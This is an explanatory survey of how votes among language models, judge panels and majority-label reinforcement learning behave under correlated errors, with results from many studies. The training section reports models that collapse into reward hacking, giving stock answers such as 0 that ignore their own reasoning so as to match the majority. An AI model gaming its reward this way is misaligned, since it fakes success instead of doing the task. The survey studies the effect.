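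A vote among different models should be compared with repeated samples from the best model at the same total cost, which may mean a different number of votes. If a sample costs 10 cents from the best model and 1 cent from each of two others, 60 cents buys either six samples from the best model or five from each of the three. The mix includes only one fewer sample from the best model, but the two cheap models have ten votes to its five, so the votes probably need to be weighted.

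The evaluator should also choose the best single model, the members of the pool and any weights on one set of questions, then compare the pool with that model on another set. Trying many pools and reporting only the highest score favors the pool, because some will do well by luck.

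## How independent are the errors of different models?

Different models share many of their errors, though fewer than repeated samples from one model do. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured error correlation on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that errors always fall on the same questions. The average was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. Samples from one model are drawn independently, but their errors are correlated because they all face the same hard questions.

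### How often two models make the same error

Suppose two models judge whether claims are true or false. Model 1 is wrong on a share $p_1$ of the claims and model 2 on a share $p_2$. Each claim has only one wrong answer, so the models agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share $p_1p_2$ of the claims.

To allow for correlation, score each error as 1 and each correct judgment as 0. The variance of model 1's score is $p_1(1-p_1)$, and the covariance of the two scores is the rate at which both models are wrong minus $p_1p_2$. The error correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

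$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept. The table assumes the two models have the same error rate.

| Error rate of each model | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.26$ | $\rho = 0.36$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
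| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.098 |

When two models each have an error rate of 0.10, even a correlation of 0.26 between their errors more than triples the number of shared errors compared with independent errors. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes only about a fifth of the shared errors, while halving both models' error rates removes more than half.

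### Agreement on wrong answers

When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On a test with four options per question, pairs of models from a group of 71 agreed in 60% of these cases on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another test, where most questions had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 agreed in 42% of these cases, compared with 13% for random wrong choices.

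Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on these tests. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

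Wrong official answers in the tests may explain part of the link with accuracy. As models improve, questions with such answers make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and good models will tend to agree on those questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions on the MMLU-Pro test wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

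Faulty answer keys aren't always the main cause of correlated errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, where errors are correlated if models overestimate or underestimate the same quantities. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

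Forecasts were even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

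### The error floor of a large pool

If errors were independent, a large enough pool of models with better than even accuracy would get every yes-or-no question right. With correlated errors, the error rate can level off above zero. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* calculates this floor for models that all have the same accuracy $\alpha$ and are all equally correlated:

1. Each question has a shared component $U$, which is low for hard questions. Each model $j$ also has a component of its own, $\xi_j$. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
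2. Model $j$'s score on the question is $Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$. The model is wrong if the score is below $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$. This makes each model wrong with probability $1-\alpha$.
3. With very many models, the individual components average out. The majority is then wrong whenever $U$ is so low that each model is more likely wrong than right, which happens when $\sqrt{\rho}\,U < \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$.
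4. The probability of this is

$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is a latent correlation. It describes the underlying scores $Z_j$ and is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. At an accuracy of 0.8, for example, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.29. The floors at that accuracy are:

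| Latent correlation | Error floor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |

With a latent correlation of 0.5, pooling can therefore reduce the error rate from 20% to about 12% at best. In this statistical model, that limit holds for any number of language models and any way of combining their answers.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote can't return the correct answer if no model gave it. The co-failure rate is the share of questions on which every model in a pool is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that accuracy can't exceed 1 minus this rate for any method that returns one of the models' answers, whether it takes a vote or uses a router to choose a model for each question. This limit doesn't apply to methods that can produce a new answer, such as having another model merge several drafts.

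The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine the co-failure rate. Here are two invented pools of three models, each tested on 100 yes-or-no questions. In both pools, every model is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on 8, so the error correlation is 0.25 for every pair.

| Number of questions with | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 56 | 64 |
| One model wrong | 36 | 12 |
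| Two models wrong | 0 | 24 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |

Pool A has a co-failure rate of 8%, and therefore a ceiling of 92%, while Pool B has a ceiling of 100%. Yet a majority vote is wrong on 8 questions with Pool A and 24 with Pool B. Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine the co-failure rate in any pool of three or more models, so it has to be measured directly on questions with known answers.

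Chen did this with 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500. All the models were wrong on the same 17 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model scored 83.6%, so always picking a correct answer when at least one model gave it would have added 11.2 points. A statistical model of correlated scores, like the one used for the error floor, predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.3% when fitted to all the pairwise correlations.

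Such predictions get worse as a pool grows, which suggests that some questions defeat all the models for a common reason. Suppose that 5% of questions defeat every model and that each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. The co-failure rate of $m$ models is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^m$$

This is 8.8% for two models and 5.0% for ten, and it never falls below 5%.

The measured 5.2% probably overestimates how often current models all fail on these problems. Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone got 98% on MATH-500, and the co-failure rate of any pool that includes a model with that score can't exceed 2%. Chen's pool included newer models, so the automatic grading or limits on answer length may have caused some correct solutions to be counted as failures.

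On multiple-choice science questions, the co-failure rate was close to zero. For each of 130 GPQA Diamond questions, at least one of 52 models was right. With so many models and only four options, lucky guesses alone could produce this result.

Chen then removed the options and asked the questions again, and a panel of five language models graded the answers. All the models were wrong on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The test format can therefore change the co-failure rate a lot even when the subject stays the same.

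### Choosing models with different errors

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if models' errors were independent, the best pool of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a more varied pool of less accurate models can do better. On one medical question in the paper, a pool of models from four companies with an average accuracy of 72% gave the right answer, while a pool of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong.

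Combining models from different families is the simplest way to get variety, but it may barely reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims. They judged the claims with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They used mass-mean and logistic probes, which learn to separate true claims from false ones in different ways.

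| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, errors were less correlated across model families, but shared acceptance of false claims fell with only one probe. The formula for two models explains why the benefit was so small. About half of the shared errors would have occurred even if the models erred independently, and lowering the correlation doesn't remove those.

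Shared acceptance fell from 13.3% to 9.1% when Gorbett and colleagues used mass-mean probes instead of the models' own yes-or-no outputs. Almost all of the drop came from the probes' lower error rates, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose pools by measured diversity instead of model family. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file compressor. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. They corrected the result for response length and character frequency, then used it to measure how differently two models write.

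They then scored all 501,942 possible pools of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other pools of similar accuracy, on ten benchmarks. A pool gave an answer only if at least three of its models agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse pools | Comparison pools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The diverse pools gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. Without that benchmark, the average reduction in wrong answers would be 0.9 instead of 1.3.

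The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Diversity removed about a tenth of the wrong answers in Tieman and Markou's study, and about a tenth of the shared errors with Gorbett and colleagues' mass-mean probe. Tieman and Markou also compared pools of equal accuracy, but a developer who swaps in a model from another family may lose accuracy. Choosing diverse models therefore seems worthwhile when their accuracy is similar, but the gain is modest. Nobody has yet shown that this measure works for models outside the 38.

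### Panels of models that grade other models

Evaluators often use several language models as judges, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. The formula for repeated samples also applies to a panel, so $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$ provide $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ effective votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent votes.

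The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 69.2% and made their errors more correlated.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors" are defensible readings that most people didn't share. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

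The number of effective votes measures how precisely a panel's average vote estimates the judges' typical behavior. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Pools A and B above both have two effective votes, but one pool's majority is wrong three times as often as the other's.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors are more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges.

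| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies had the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority. Adding the other eight more than doubled the number of effective votes but made the majority less accurate. On 300 pairs from a safety test, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the panel of eleven was more accurate than the panel of three (71.3% against 68.0%). The number of effective votes is therefore useful for judging how much evidence a panel provides, but a poor target when choosing its members.

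Correlated judges can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems' responses to 100 prompts, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 prompts. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs from one category of RewardBench. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. In two other categories, the choice of test changed the result at most 2% of the time. Counting each pair once is safer because it doesn't require the judges to be independent.

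When evaluators use a judge model's own answers as the answer key, shared errors inflate the scores of weaker models. Kim and colleagues found that the judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

Using another type of judge may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that the two types made correlated errors. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

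### What agreement shows without an answer key

Without an answer key, a panel's unanimity alone doesn't show whether its answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that this is true even when the models are independent. Five independent models that are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions all agree on 17% of them, and so do five that are each right only 30% of the time. The unanimous answer is correct 98.6% of the time in the first case and 1.4% in the second, so agreement is reassuring only if there is some other reason to think that the models are usually right.

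If the models are independent, equally accurate and usually right, the size of the majority's lead in votes shows how far to trust it. If each of 14 models is 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8–6. Correlated errors make the lead weaker evidence. Unusually low disagreement can be a sign of correlated errors, but models also agree often when questions are easy. Sasahara and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting for difficulty and for differences in accuracy before concluding that errors are shared. These adjustments usually require questions with known answers.

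The reliability of a unanimous answer also varies widely between tests. When all four models in Liu's panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The second figure may be too low for these models. The panel got only 46% of all MMLU-Pro questions right, while Chen measured an accuracy of 85% for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a smaller sample of the same test.

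When two models disagree on a question, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the questions, their average error rate is at least 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some answers are wrong even when models agree on them. They paired claims so that exactly one of each pair is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, and asked about each claim separately. If two models both accept both claims, we know they share an error without knowing which claim is false.

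This method gives only a minimum for the rate of shared errors. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Those six contradictions are visible in the votes. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so there is no joint contradiction and the votes alone can't reveal the shared error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the minimum from this method was only 2 to 11%.

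Gorbett and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of unlabeled votes can put an upper bound below 100% on the error rate of jointly accepted claims. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair can turn a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any votes. To find out how often a panel is wrong when it agrees, someone has to check a random sample of the agreed answers against a source that doesn't depend on the same models.

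## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answer?

Training a model on its own majority answers can make it much more accurate, but can also make it give the same wrong answer in every sample. The training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For math problems, the score usually comes from an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the score comes from a majority vote instead.

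### From a vote to a reward

One update works like this:

1. Draw 64 samples on a question and take the most frequent answer as the label.
2. Keep 32 of the samples. Give each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Subtract the average reward $\bar r$ for the question and divide by the standard deviation $s$. The result, $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, is the sample's advantage.
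4. Adjust the weights so that samples with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The changed model then casts the next votes.

The average reward on a question is essentially the agreement rate, so this training maximizes agreement.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 samples share one answer, 10 share another, and four give other answers. The average reward is 18/32, or 0.56.

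| Answer | Samples | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 18 | 1 | +0.88 |
| Second most frequent | 10 | 0 | −1.13 |
| Others | 4 | 0 | −1.13 |

If the most frequent answer is right, all 32 rewards are correct and the update makes the right answer more likely. In the example, the most frequent answer is wrong and the second answer is right, but the advantages are the same because the procedure doesn't use an answer key. The update therefore favors the wrong answer over the right one, and only the four samples with other wrong answers get the correct reward. The wrong answer is then likely to win the next vote by a larger margin.

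### The reported gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same test. The table shows single-sample accuracy in percent before and after training. AMC is a US school math competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
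| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded for matching its own majority answer, it improved on MATH-500 almost as much as when it was rewarded for matching the correct answer. After training, its single samples were more accurate than its majority vote had been before training.

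Some of the improvement probably comes from changes in how the model writes its answers rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them and used 624 tokens on average. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably losing points because its answers are too long or not in the required form, and both are easy to fix.

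### Why wrong labels do less harm than expected

At the start of training, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on AIME 2024 were right, yet 92% of the rewards based on them were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". Suppose the majority answer among 32 samples is wrong and appears five times, two samples are right, and the other 25 contain various other errors. Those 25 don't match the majority answer, so they get no reward, just as they would if graded against an answer key. The model's wrong answers on AIME were similarly scattered, with the most frequent answer making up only 16.6% of its samples.

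The 92% makes the rewards look better than they are. The model was right in only about 13% of its samples, so a program that never gave a reward would be correct about 87% of the time. In the example with five matching samples, all five rewards go to the same wrong answer. Those samples each have an advantage of +2.3 and the rest have −0.4, so the update still favors the wrong answer.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each update adds up the changes from many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The changes from wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while those from correct labels share a direction. In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated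 that the update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them.

They also tested the explanation by corrupting the rewards from an answer key. They measured the effect with the cosine between the expected updates under the corrupted and true rewards, which is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by a common rule, which penalized the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made it negative. Whether the wrong rewards share a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are, so majority labels should do the most damage where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions.

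### How the training collapses

The gains often don't last. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what would happen to a single question if each round of training ran to its optimum. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer before a round and $p'$ its probability afterwards, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Then

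$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round of training on the majority answer multiplies that answer's odds by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 2, and a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, it gives that wrong answer 96% of the time and the right one 2%. In practice, updates move the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer, and training on other questions can counteract them, as Wilson and colleagues found.

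A model trained on many questions can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to all of them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems. At first, its accuracy on other tests rose as fast as when it was trained with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was producing nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

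In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B still wrote out its reasoning but learned to give a final answer that didn't follow from it. In one sample, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. In another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both earned the full reward because all the other samples for the same problems also answered 0.

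Changing the training settings mostly delays the collapse. He et al. tuned four settings for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training questions mattered more. Over 600 steps, the model stayed stable when trained on 128 questions or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. recommend stopping when accuracy peaks, which requires measuring accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers.

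Training on a small set of questions can still make a model less accurate. In the November 2026 study *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, and its agreement rate climbed towards 1 while its accuracy fell to zero.

The model had little accuracy to lose there, since it started at 0.8%. On the math questions of MMLU-Pro, the same kind of training cut the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.5% on those questions and collapsed completely, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six tests in the study.

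### Too few samples or a wrong favorite

A majority label can be wrong because too few samples were drawn to identify the model's most likely answer, or because that answer is itself wrong. More sampling reduces the first kind of error but makes the second more consistent. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a vote of three still produces the right label about a third of the time, but a vote of 101 almost never does. In the November 2026 study, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 made a small Qwen model's labels and accuracy steadier on AMC problems, as expected when there are fewer errors of the first kind.

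The study's own method also addresses only the first kind, by updating the model more cautiously on questions where the majority is weak. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but these include two in which every method collapsed, one of them with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. A strong majority for a wrong answer can't be distinguished from a strong majority for a right one by the vote alone, so correcting it requires outside information.

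### Checking answers with code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gets some of that information by running code. A language model turns each sample's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the sample's answer, that sample gets extra votes when the label is chosen.

Suppose a verified sample counts as five votes. In the example with 18 wrong and 10 right samples, the check might pass eight of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. The right answer would then have 8 × 5 + 2 = 42 votes and the wrong one 5 + 17 = 22, so the label would be right.

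| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Before training | Plain majority labels | Labels with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Averaged over these three tests, the checks added 1.5 to 2.9 points for each of five small models. The largest gain in the study, 5 points on AIME, amounts to only one or two of the 30 problems.

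Code catches mistakes in calculation more easily than mistakes in understanding. In the duck egg problem, a sample that leaves out the eggs used for baking computes (16 − 3) × 2 = 26. A program that repeats this calculation also gives 26, so the wrong answer passes the check.

### Learning to correct the reward

Shen and colleagues instead trained a second model, the corrector, to judge answers. They used a limited set of questions with known answers, kept separate from the later training questions, and put extra weight on wrong answers that had won the vote and right answers that had lost it. The corrector stays fixed during the later training. It scores the most frequent answer from 0 to 9 and accepts it at 5 or above. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most frequent one. If neither passes, every sample gets a reward of 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update.

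The table gives single-sample accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B with correctors of two sizes.

| Source of the reward | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 14.0% |
| Majority vote | 56.1% | 20.2% |
| Vote with a 1.7-billion-parameter corrector | 57.1% | 21.5% |
| Vote with a 4-billion-parameter corrector | 59.4% | 24.8% |
| Real answers | 64.6% | 24.7% |

Shen and colleagues tried nine combinations of model, test and corrector, and the corrector improved on the plain vote in all of them. But a corrector the same size as the model being trained added only about one point in this table. The larger gains came from a bigger corrector, so they partly reflect help from a stronger model.

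The corrector also makes mistakes. On 92,160 samples from one training run, it rewarded 73% fewer wrong answers than the vote did, but it withheld the reward from more right answers. In total, incorrect rewards fell from 5,100 to 3,365.

Other methods rely on the model's own signals. *Beyond Majority Voting* weights votes by the model's confidence and gives different groups of samples their own labels. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 52.7%, compared with 47.1% for plain majority labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if its majority is strong enough, which excludes doubtful labels but keeps a wrong answer that nearly every sample gives.

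### Agreement before and after training

Because the reward is the agreement rate, a rise in agreement during this training does not by itself show whether accuracy has improved. He and colleagues selected 32 questions on which almost all of a model's majority answers were wrong and trained the model on them. Agreement rose and the model became more accurate on AIME 2024 and AMC problems, even though none of the labels were right after 100 steps. In the runs that collapsed, agreement also rose, but accuracy on other questions fell.

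Agreement can become a worse guide to accuracy even when training goes well. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions for 20 steps, one with majority labels and one with real answers. Over the first 15 steps, the copies were equally accurate on those questions. With majority labels, the gap between the agreement rate and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while with real answers it stayed at 9 or 10. An agreement rate of 0.8 therefore indicates a different accuracy before and after training on majority labels, so a cutoff for accepting answers has to be tested again.

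Voting also improves accuracy less after such training. On MATH-500, which the model hadn't trained on, training with majority labels raised single-sample accuracy by 24 points but raised voted accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%. A copy of the model trained on real answers reached 84.5% with voting.
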